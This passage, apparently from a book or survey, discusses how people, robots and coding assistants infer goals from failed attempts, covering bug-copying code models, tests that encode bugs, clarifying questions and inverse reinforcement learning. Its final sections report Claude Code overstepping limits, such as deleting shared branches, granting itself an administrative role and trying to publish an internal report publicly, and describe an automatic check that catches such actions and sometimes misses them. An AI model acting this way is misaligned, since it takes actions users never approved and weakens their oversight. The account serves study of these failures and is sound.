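People made the same distinction less clearly. Of 20 who watched a live teacher, six learned to fill every hole, one learned to leave out the hidden block, and 13 came up with some other rule, such as one about the number of pegs or their arrangement. Of 21 who saw only pictures of the finished blocks, one learned to fill every hole, 12 learned to leave out the hidden block, and eight came up with some other rule. Breazeal and colleagues emphasise that the robot's rule matched the most popular human rule in each condition, but most people who watched a live teacher chose something else. One group worked with real blocks and the other picked from a set of images, which may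 account for some of the gap between them.

### When to step in, and with what

The experiment tests whether Leonardo can choose the right help, but not whether it can tell if an actor is in difficulty or when help is unwelcome. The actor tried the lock's combinations in order and needed 30 to 45 seconds to reach the right one, a delay that Breazeal and colleagues chose to give the helper time. Every actor also wanted food. None was checking that a box was locked, for example, which would have been the equivalent of throwing the marker on the floor on purpose.

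The controls in Warneken and Tomasello's study test this in toddlers, at least for some tasks. Deciding when to step in is still difficult for machines, as the simulated helper in *MindHelper* showed.

A helper that is unsure of the goal has to weigh acting now against waiting for better evidence. Suppose a person's hand is between the two locks, and a robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants cookies. If it opens the cookie box at once, it has a 40% chance of offering the wrong food. If it waits five seconds, she may settle on one lock and make her goal clear. That delay matters little when the lock takes 40 seconds to open, but it would be too long if she were about to knock over a glass.

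Sometimes the helper doesn't need to know the exact goal. An infant who opens a cabinet for a man with his arms full helps him whichever shelf he has in mind, and a robot that can open both boxes can help someone whichever food they want. The people in Breazeal and colleagues' experiment could use only one food item per task. Their choices therefore gave evidence of which goal they had inferred, but they couldn't offer both items, which is the simplest way to help someone whose goal is uncertain.

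## Faulty code as evidence of what a user wants

A programmer who asks a coding assistant to fix a function gives it a failed attempt. The code reveals more about the programmer's goal than a falling loop reveals about a demonstrator's, because programmers write down part of their goal.

A function's name usually describes its job, and comments explain individual steps. The structure gives clues too, since a function that divides a sum by n is probably averaging n things. A test runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected answer, so it gives an exact example of the goal. When a test fails, the error message usually shows both. When a program crashes, the message shows where it stopped, but often not what it should have done. The user's request can be a full specification or just "fix this".

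Any of these clues can mislead. Programmers change what a function does without renaming it, and they make mistakes in tests as well as in code.

### Three repairs for one function

Suppose a user sends an assistant this Python function and asks it to fix the problem:

```python
def average_last_n(values, n):
    recent = values[-n-1:-1]
    return sum(recent) / n
```

The second line selects n items but stops just before the last item in the list. One test runs the function on the list 2, 4, 6, 8 to average the last two items. The expected result is 7, the average of 6 and 8, but the function returns 5, the average of 4 and 6.

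| What may have happened | Evidence that would support it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | The function's name, the test, and how easily programmers miscount by one | Select `values[-n:]`, which includes the final item |
| The test is wrong | Every real list in the program ends with a total, which the test's list lacks | Add the total, 20, to the end of the test's list |
| The omission is deliberate | A comment explains that the latest reading is always incomplete | Keep the code, change the expected answer to 5, and choose a clearer name |

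The name and the test are both evidence for changing the code, and without other evidence that is probably the right repair. But the faulty line is some evidence against it. The correct expression is shorter, so the author seems to have done extra work to leave out the final item. As with the drops near the prong, the observer has to compare how likely the author would be to write this code given each goal.

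All three repairs make the test pass, so a passing test can't show which one the user wanted. A function that always returned 7 would pass too.

### Early models continued the bug

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, reports that the model wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors or mistyped characters. Code with such bugs often runs but gives a wrong answer. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

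The performance gap between prompts with and without bugs grew as the models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models still wrote more correct code, even from buggy prompts. It attributes the widening gap to imitation. Codex learned to predict how code continues, and buggy code is more likely to be followed by more bugs. Its training therefore encouraged it to treat a bug as a clue to the next line rather than to what the programmer wanted.

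OpenAI's researchers called this a failure of alignment because Codex could write better code than it did. They thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts were too unfamiliar to Codex, because the training data contained plenty of poor code.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, measured the effect on unfinished functions. They gave models a task description and the start of a program, which contained a potential bug, a small change that would make an otherwise correct ending fail. In one set of problems, they reversed an operator, such as changing a plus to a minus. In the other, they used the beginnings of failed coding contest submissions. The table shows how often one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, produced a program that passed the tests.

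| Partial code the model received | Reversed operator | Contest submission |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| With a potential bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| With a potential bug, after another model rewrote the most suspicious line | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |

Unlike the toddlers who hung up the loop, these models continued from the mistake to another failure.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the models could only add to the code, not correct it. With `average_last_n`, a model that received the first two lines would have to leave `recent` unused and select the items again. Dinh and colleagues point out that a correct ending is often still possible. They describe the partial code as a user's "good-faith effort" to show what they want, which a model should use as a hint and at worst discard. The models did not meet this standard, since they did better with the code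 removed.

The method that rewrote a suspicious line looked for the symbols that differed most from those a model predicted. This can find slips, but it could also treat the deliberate omission of an incomplete reading as a mistake.

Models can also reproduce an old bug that isn't in their prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models real code that stopped just before a line that had once contained a bug. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original. The models may have memorised the buggy version, or the preceding code may lead both people and models to make the same mistake.

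### Do current models still copy mistakes?

Current coding agents can edit any part of a project and run it, so they don't have to keep a user's first few lines. But they still copy faults from nearby code, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

Researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again from a short description. For each of 20 tasks, they prepared two copies of the project, with the same piece removed and the same description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure in one copy than in the other, for example because it lacked a check on the size of an input.

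All five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every agent but did not close it.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. So, as with Codex, lack of ability explains only part of the result.

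Users often want an agent to follow nearby code, because programmers like a project to have a consistent style. In a separate set of tasks, agents added a new application beside existing ones. Telling them to match the existing style made them more likely to copy security practices, both good and bad. Telling them to be careful reduced both kinds of copying. The warning apparently made the agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell its conventions from its mistakes.

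These faults were in neighbouring code, not in the function the user wanted help with. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test by Dinh and colleagues. It gives models the same programming tasks with different faulty programs to repair. People made some of these programs by introducing one to four small mistakes into a correct solution, and others were failed attempts by weaker language models.

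GPT-5.2 solved 46.5% of the tasks from scratch and repaired 67.7% of the programs into which people had introduced small mistakes. When it started from another model's failed attempt without seeing the test output, it succeeded only 17% to 20% of the time. With the test output, it succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, about the same as when it started from scratch.

Faulty code helped when most of it was right. Worse attempts hindered the model unless it was also shown how they had failed. The task descriptions already stated the goal, so the results don't show whether a model can infer an unstated goal from faulty code. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.2.

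A plausible mistake can mislead a model more than an obvious one. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who reuses code that adds two status values. In her program, each value is a set of on-off flags, so she needs to combine them with bitwise OR instead. Both operations give 3 for 1 and 2, but for 1 and 1, addition gives 2 instead of the correct 1.

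When the reused code contained a plus sign, GPT-4o gave the wrong operator a probability of 100%. It chose the right one when the researchers replaced the plus sign with a blank or with a minus sign, which made no sense for combining values. Across the benchmark, the best of four models fixed 52.47% of bugs of this general kind, in which code that suited its original setting was wrong in a new one.

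*Comment Traps* (2025) tested the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor on files containing faulty code that had been commented out so that it would not run. A programmer may comment out code to mark it as something to avoid, but its presence led the assistants to write more faulty code. Telling them to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

### Writing down the intention before the repair

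One way to avoid continuing a mistake is to work out what the code should do before changing it. Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2024), in *SpecRover*, built a system that does this for bug reports. It uses several language-model agents:

1. One agent writes a test that reproduces the reported problem.
2. Another searches the project and, for each function it reads, describes what the function should do in light of the report.
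3. A third uses these descriptions to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. A reviewer runs the new test before and after the patch and compares the results with the report. Its instructions warn that "both the test and the patch may be wrong."
5. If the reviewer rejects the patch, it sends back an explanation for another try. If it accepts the patch, the system runs the project's existing tests.

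In one case, a function in the scikit-learn library crashed on a list of text labels because it tried to convert them to numbers. The system inferred that the function should check such a list without converting it. Its first patch fixed only one of the two conversions. The reviewer noticed that the crash would still happen, and the next patch fixed both.

The existing tests can also reject a correct patch, because fixing a problem sometimes means changing behaviour that an old test checks for. If every patch fails some of these tests, another agent chooses the one that best fits the bug report.

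Ruan and colleagues tried the system on 300 real bug reports and feature requests. Its patches passed the tests for 93 of them, but 37 of these patches (40%) behaved differently from the developers' own. Of those 37, 29 changed the right functions in the wrong way. Fewer than 37 probably missed the intention, since a patch can differ from the developer's in some case that nobody cares about.

The researchers also checked the inferred intentions directly. In 71% of 101 cases, the system's description of a function matched the purpose the developer had given in the title of the real fix. They examined only cases in which the system had changed the same functions as the developer, so its accuracy over all the reports may be lower.

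The reviewer accepted 52 patches along with their tests, but only half of those patches were correct. The system mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models would make the same errors.

### What was the student trying to do?

Teachers also have to infer intentions from wrong answers. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. Both answers follow from one faulty rule, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The pupil was trying to subtract and needs help with borrowing. A tutoring program could find this out by checking which rule in a list of common faulty ones reproduces the pupil's answers.

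Given a student's faulty program, a system could look for the correct program that requires the fewest changes and assume the student was aiming for it. This would go wrong if the student's whole approach was mistaken, because the nearest correct program might use a method the student never had in mind.

Contest websites provide a way to check, because they record what people did after their program failed. For *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) collected about 3,000 submissions from seven people who had started competing as undergraduates. They matched each of 567 failed programs with the same person's later solution to the same problem. They then asked three OpenAI models to fix the failed programs while changing as few lines as possible.

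The similarity measure divides the number of lines two programs share by the total number of shared, deleted and added lines. If a student fixes a ten-line program by replacing one line, nine lines are shared, one is deleted and one is added, so the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. A model that replaces three lines scores 7/13, or 0.54. Dividing the model's score by the student's gives 0.66, and any ratio below 1 means the model kept less of the student's program than the student did.

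The models tended to change more lines than the students had, and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution. They also solved more problems when they started from scratch than when they repaired a failed program, even if that program was close to the student's solution. GPT-5.2, by contrast, did better with slightly faulty code than with none. The contest problems are public, so the models may have seen solutions in training, which would make starting from scratch easier. The instruction to change little may also have made the repairs less successful.

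A new solution is fine for someone who only needs a working program, but a student who wants to know what went wrong may learn little from it. Stoica and colleagues also left out pairs with a similarity below 0.6, so their results don't cover most cases in which a student gave up on one approach and tried another.

### When the clues disagree

In the `average_last_n` example, the test and the code disagree. An assistant might trust the test because somebody wrote it to specify what the code should do. Trusting the test is less safe if a language model wrote it after reading the faulty code.

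Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, introduced small faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of these tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code.

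In one case, a bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so ordinary use of the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred.

The procedure encouraged such results because the model could revise each test up to six times to make it pass on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues allowed these revisions because existing test generators also treat the code as correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also describes a model that treated a bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test to match it.

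These tests can make a fault harder to correct. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% still accepted the fault at the end. If a model had written the test for `average_last_n` this way, the expected value would be 5, and the test would fail once a programmer corrected the function.

A model can also give too little weight to the request. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), changing a single word altered what a programming task required, but only 54% of the models' answers changed in response. When the researchers removed 90% of the description, 85% of the answers still passed the tests for the original task. The models may have recognised well-known problems and solved the familiar versions. If so, a user who wants a slight variation on a common task could receive code for the common version.

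### When coding agents ask

If asked, a user can often clarify what they want in a few words. In tests of *SpecRover*, 107 of the 207 reports that the system failed to resolve had ambiguous descriptions. But questions take up the user's time, so an agent has to weigh that against the consequences of a wrong guess.

An agent can find a useful question by writing several programs and seeing where they behave differently. For `average_last_n`, some repairs would return 7 for the test's list and others 5, so the agent could ask whether the average should include the latest item. ClarifyGPT generates questions from such disagreements. According to *CONTRA* (2026), it asks many unnecessary ones, perhaps because programs can also differ in ways the user doesn't care about. Agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

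*CONTRA* adds a step that filters out unnecessary questions. With up to five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking what was needed and avoiding the rest for all four agents tested, including one that used GPT-5.5.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) suggests what coding agents leave to guesswork. It compared the work of three agents with lists of what they should have established before writing any code. All three were most reliable on the purpose and scope of the task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, established only 42.0% of the necessary points about how the code was organised and 41.9% of those about what the data meant. Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2%, for code organisation.

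An agent that understood the purpose of `average_last_n` could therefore still miss that every list ends with a total. In the same benchmark, Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, but only 41.6% of those about the constraints on that change and how to check it.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions and found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. Users also have to be able to answer the questions. For example, someone who reports a wrong average may know whether today's reading is complete but not which part of the program adds the total.

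Some tests of whether an agent asks clarifying questions include an instruction to ask them. *ClarEval* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not guess the user's intent if it is unclear." An agent that asks good questions after reading this instruction might still guess when an ordinary user doesn't give one.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent question a simulated client before building a program. It scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the program, much as Zandonati and colleagues scored inferred goals separately from a robot's plans.

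### OpenAI's guidelines on intent

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, thezvi summed up its strategy as "do what I mean" and considered language models good at this.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the change, says that a user's instructions are normally the clearest sign of what the user values. It also says that models should use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

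If the user of `average_last_n` asks only for a fix, the instruction doesn't specify whether to change the code or the test. Adding that the test must stay as it is rules out two of the three repairs in the table. It doesn't explicitly rule out a function that always returns 7, but a model following the user's intent would not write one.

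## When an observer infers a goal the person did not have

Over-attribution means attributing to a person a goal they did not have, or being more certain about a goal than the evidence supports. A toddler who hangs up a loop, a robot that finishes someone's kick, and a coding assistant that follows a user's intent instead of the exact wording of a request must all infer the person's goal correctly.

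### What else the person may have been doing

Someone who seems to fail at a task may be doing something different:

- A woman exploring a new camera turns a dial back and forth and never takes a picture.
- An engineer testing a login page types the wrong password three times to check that the account locks.
- A father makes his daughter laugh by trying on her tiny hat and letting it fall off.
- A carpentry teacher bends a nail to show what happens when the hammer lands at an angle.
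- A man reaches for a biscuit, remembers that dinner is nearly ready, and pulls back his hand.
- A caretaker slides a key in and out of a lock without turning it. He is working graphite into the lock, which won't occur to an observer who thinks of keys only as a way to open doors.
- A footballer in front of an open goal kicks the ball out of play so that an injured opponent can get treatment.

If an engineer enters a wrong password on purpose as a test, an observer trying to help might type the right one and ruin it. A man who reaches for a biscuit and then changes his mind is a different case, because the observer could be right about his earlier goal and still be wrong to hand him the biscuit.

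What people do after an apparent failure often shows what they meant to do. The engineer writes down the result, and the father looks at his daughter. A video that stops at the apparent failure omits this evidence. Tone of voice helps toddlers avoid copying accidents, but it can mislead here because a father who is joking may well say "Whoops!"

### An odd goal or a bad attempt

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the general result, cited by Schwarzer and colleagues, that behaviour alone cannot distinguish an odd goal pursued well from an ordinary goal pursued badly. They describe a person with a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer both R and p from it.

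Any behaviour is compatible with any reward under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer can't rule out any reward.

The table applies their argument to the adult who drops the loop beside the prong.

| Reward | Planner | What the drop would mean |
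|---|---|---|
| Hanging the loop scores 1 | Aims for the highest score, with clumsy hands | He tried to hang it and missed |
| Whatever he does scores 1 | Picks the highest score | He wanted to drop it exactly as he did |
| Whatever he does scores −1 | Picks the lowest score | He wanted to do anything else, and chose the worst action |
| Everything scores 0 | Ignores the score and drops the loop | He wanted nothing |
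| Hanging the loop scores −1 | Aims for the lowest score, with clumsy hands | He wanted the loop off the prong, but always tries to do what he least wants |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three middle rows need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The last row adds only two minus signs to the first, so a robot cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. A robot that chose the opposite would work against the person as effectively as it could.

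Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this part a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest because a long explanation could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on this conjecture.

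In their example of opposite goals, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might call because she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his confident manner that his hand is better. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help an observer tell which goal she has, but only if the observer already assumes a good deal about people.

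### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Their result does not establish how many of these assumptions an observer needs.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested modest assumptions about how a person plans and what an observer knows. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and either that the person's behaviour is close to the best possible or that the observer knows the person's goal in some tasks. An observer using the last assumption could first watch an adult who has been asked to hang keys on a hook. If he usually misses by 3 cm, a loop that later lands 3 cm from a prong looks like an attempt to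 hang it there.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan as simulated people did in small navigation tasks, then used it to infer what those people wanted. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss outweighed the benefit, even when the network had learned from tasks with known goals. The researchers conclude that observers will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

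An observer who assumes the wrong bias can infer a strange goal. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes that people overvalue immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

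A bias can also reveal a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would avoid a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so an observer couldn't infer the preference from their path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

Kim and colleagues express the assumption as a number for each demonstrator. Someone sets an upper limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all these limits. Suppose one person drops the loop 3 cm to the left of the prong, another drops it 3 cm to the right, and each misses their target by no more than 4 cm. The first person's target lies between 7 cm left and 1 cm right, and the second's between 1 cm left and 7 cm right. If they share a target, it is within 1 cm of the prong's centre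 line, even though both people missed it by at least 2 cm.

If the stated limit were 2 cm, no target would fit both people, and the observer would know something was wrong. A limit that is only slightly too strict could exclude the true goal without the observer noticing, so Kim and colleagues' guarantees require limits that include it. Even then, a reward that scores everything equally always fits, so the method needs further rules to choose a useful one.

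*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a system learning to imitate someone can use the wrong preferences as long as they help it imitate. An observer completing a failed attempt can tolerate less error in the inferred goal, because the person never showed the behaviour that the observer has to produce.

### A robot that loses confidence

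According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the features a learning system uses to describe a task inevitably miss things the person cared about, so the right goal may not be among those the system considers. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a way to detect when this happens.

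Their method has the robot estimate β, the measure of a person's reliability in the noisy-choice model, along with the goal. Researchers usually fix β in advance. If a movement makes sense under one of the goals, that goal gets a high probability and a high β. If the movement looks poor under every goal, β is low for all of them, and their probabilities stay close to where they started. The robot can then ask for help or ignore the movement.

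Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 goals, which gave different weights to moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from the laptop. It combined each goal with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not among the 19, the robot's confidence was low for every goal.

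From a different starting position, however, some movements that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. If someone later moved the laptop, a robot with this goal might carry hot coffee straight past the person.

Competent people could also look incompetent to the robot. It scored closeness to the table by adding up the distance throughout the movement, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot was unsure of their goal after a single demonstration, though it identified the right one from all 12 demonstrations together.

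In another study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. A much larger push suggested that the person cared about something outside those features.

When people corrected the cup's angle and the robot had no feature for angle, lowering the robot's confidence brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted than treating every push as informative did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. People also reported fewer unwanted changes with the lower-confidence method, but they did not rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push its features can't account for still hasn't learned to keep the cup upright.

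Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the person, because a skilled person with an unfamiliar goal and a clumsy person with a familiar one can both produce low confidence. They also warn that a longer list of goals makes it easier for a wrong goal to fit. This matters for newer systems that use a language model to generate possible goals. These systems are less likely to omit the right goal, but they can also generate a plausible goal for almost any movement, so they will less often detect that they have inferred the wrong one.

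### What could the person have done instead?

A robot can consider the right goal and still reject it because it misjudges what the person was able to do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control it well with a joystick. At best, this person spills three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes people can make any movement they like will conclude that the person wanted to spill coffee.

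In the noisy-choice model, the goal a robot infers depends on which outcomes it thinks the person could have produced. Suppose the robot compares "keep the coffee in" with "spill it", each scored from 0 to 1 by the share of coffee kept or spilled, with β (how strongly the person is assumed to favor higher-scoring outcomes) set to 5. The person spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot thinks they could have spilled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, this outcome is about 12 times as likely under "spill it" as under "keep the coffee in". If it thinks they could only have spilled three quarters or all of it, the same outcome is about 3.5 times as likely under "keep the coffee in" as under "spill it".

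Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them at worst learns nothing. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best option available to them. Because of this result, they have the robot compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, made by adding small errors, leaving out some joystick inputs or holding the inputs steadier.

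An observer would have to wait too long for people to show the limits of their ability, because people avoid their worst movements when they teach. If a person with β = 5 can only tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Ten students tried the method on three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the robot arm, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and carry coffee when moving the arm also tilted the cup. The method estimated the goals more accurately than either a method that assumed people could do anything or one that considered only small errors. The students also rated it significantly higher.

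All ten students tried to do the tasks but could not, so the study does not show what happens when a person's result is intentional. A person might deliberately tip out three quarters of a cup because it is too full to carry. A robot that assumes the person could not have spilled less would infer the wrong goal.

In a later air-hockey study, Losey and Sagheb treated alternative movements as candidates for what the person meant, not as movements the person had rejected. Kim and colleagues' limits address the same problem more directly, but they require knowing how good each demonstrator is.

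### Act, ask or wait

Suppose an observer is unsure of the goal. Completing the right task is worth 10 points, completing the wrong one costs 40, and doing nothing is worth 0. A question costs 1 and always leads to the right completion, so asking is worth 9. If the observer is right with probability p, acting is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

At 85% confidence, acting is worth 2.5, so the observer should ask. Acting beats doing nothing above 80%, but beats asking only above 98%.

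More generally, let p be the probability that the inferred goal is right, G the gain from the right completion, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the penalty for asking a question. Acting is better than doing nothing when p is above L / (G + L), and better than asking when p is above 1 − c / (G + L). G is 10 throughout the table.

| Situation | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Acting beats doing nothing above | Acting beats asking above |
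|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 1 | 80% | 98% |
| Mistake is easy to undo | 5 | 1 | 33% | 93% |
| Mistake is nearly impossible to undo | 400 | 1 | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Person is busy | 40 | 6 | 80% | 88% |
| Easy to undo, and person is busy | 5 | 6 | 33% | 60% |

When a mistake is easy to undo, a question with a small penalty is still worth asking when the observer is 85% sure of the goal. If the person is also busy, the observer should act and correct the result later if necessary. If the penalty for asking is more than 10, asking is worse than doing nothing.

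Waiting can also be worthwhile. Suppose that after seeing one more attempt, the observer would be 99% sure of the goal four times in five, and only 29% sure otherwise. It would act in the first case, for 9.5 points, and ask in the second, for 9. The average is 9.4, so waiting is better than asking now if the delay loses less than 0.4 points.

These thresholds are for how often the observer is right, which may differ from how sure it is. An observer that acts whenever it is 99% sure, but is right only 90% of the time, earns 5 points on average and would do better to ask. The robot that inferred people were protecting the laptop would have been too sure to ask.

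Telling a machine what you want can also be much easier than showing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of someone who wants coffee at eight every morning. To show the machine this, they would have to make coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

### AI agents that went too far

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal log in which its coding agent, Claude Code, did something the user had not intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds cases that an automatic check stopped. The table lists two cases from each.

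| Request or situation | What the agent did or tried to do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project) | Deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer |
| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | It might have been someone else's |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Chose a role with full administrative control | Far more access than the task needed |
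| An upload to an internal drive failed | Tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | The report would have left the company |

In the first two cases, the agent filled in a detail that the request left open. In the last, it probably had the right goal, sharing the report, but used a method the user had not approved. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Inferring a goal correctly doesn't give a helper permission to use any method, so knowing that a man wants a loop on a prong wouldn't justify unscrewing the prong to bring it to him.

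Anthropic also measured how often such actions did serious harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. When users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. With the automatic check, 2.4% did. Flagged sessions are unusual, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. People who chose the check may also have given the agent different work.

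The check also makes mistakes about intent. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asked to clean up a proposed change and did not mention overwriting the shared record of earlier work, but the check could treat the request as permission to overwrite it.

### Too literal, or too many questions

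An agent can avoid exceeding a request by following its exact wording, but then users have to spell everything out. Under the rules of Anthropic's check, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. A programmer who writes this below a failing test probably wants a repair, but an agent taking the words literally would answer "yes" and stop. The rule causes less trouble than it might because the agent can edit files inside the project without passing the check. Users can usually undo those edits, so a wrong guess does little harm.

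The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic also tried a version that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Constant questions cause a different problem, because people stop reading them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic reports that when 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.

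The earlier calculation assumed that a question always leads to the right completion. Suppose instead that the observer asks the person to approve its guess, and the person catches a wrong guess only 13.6% of the time. At 85% confidence, asking is then worth 2.52 points, barely more than the 2.5 for acting without asking.

People seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve, but only 3% of individual permission requests, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. Plans also let the user correct a mistaken goal once, before the agent runs many commands based on it.
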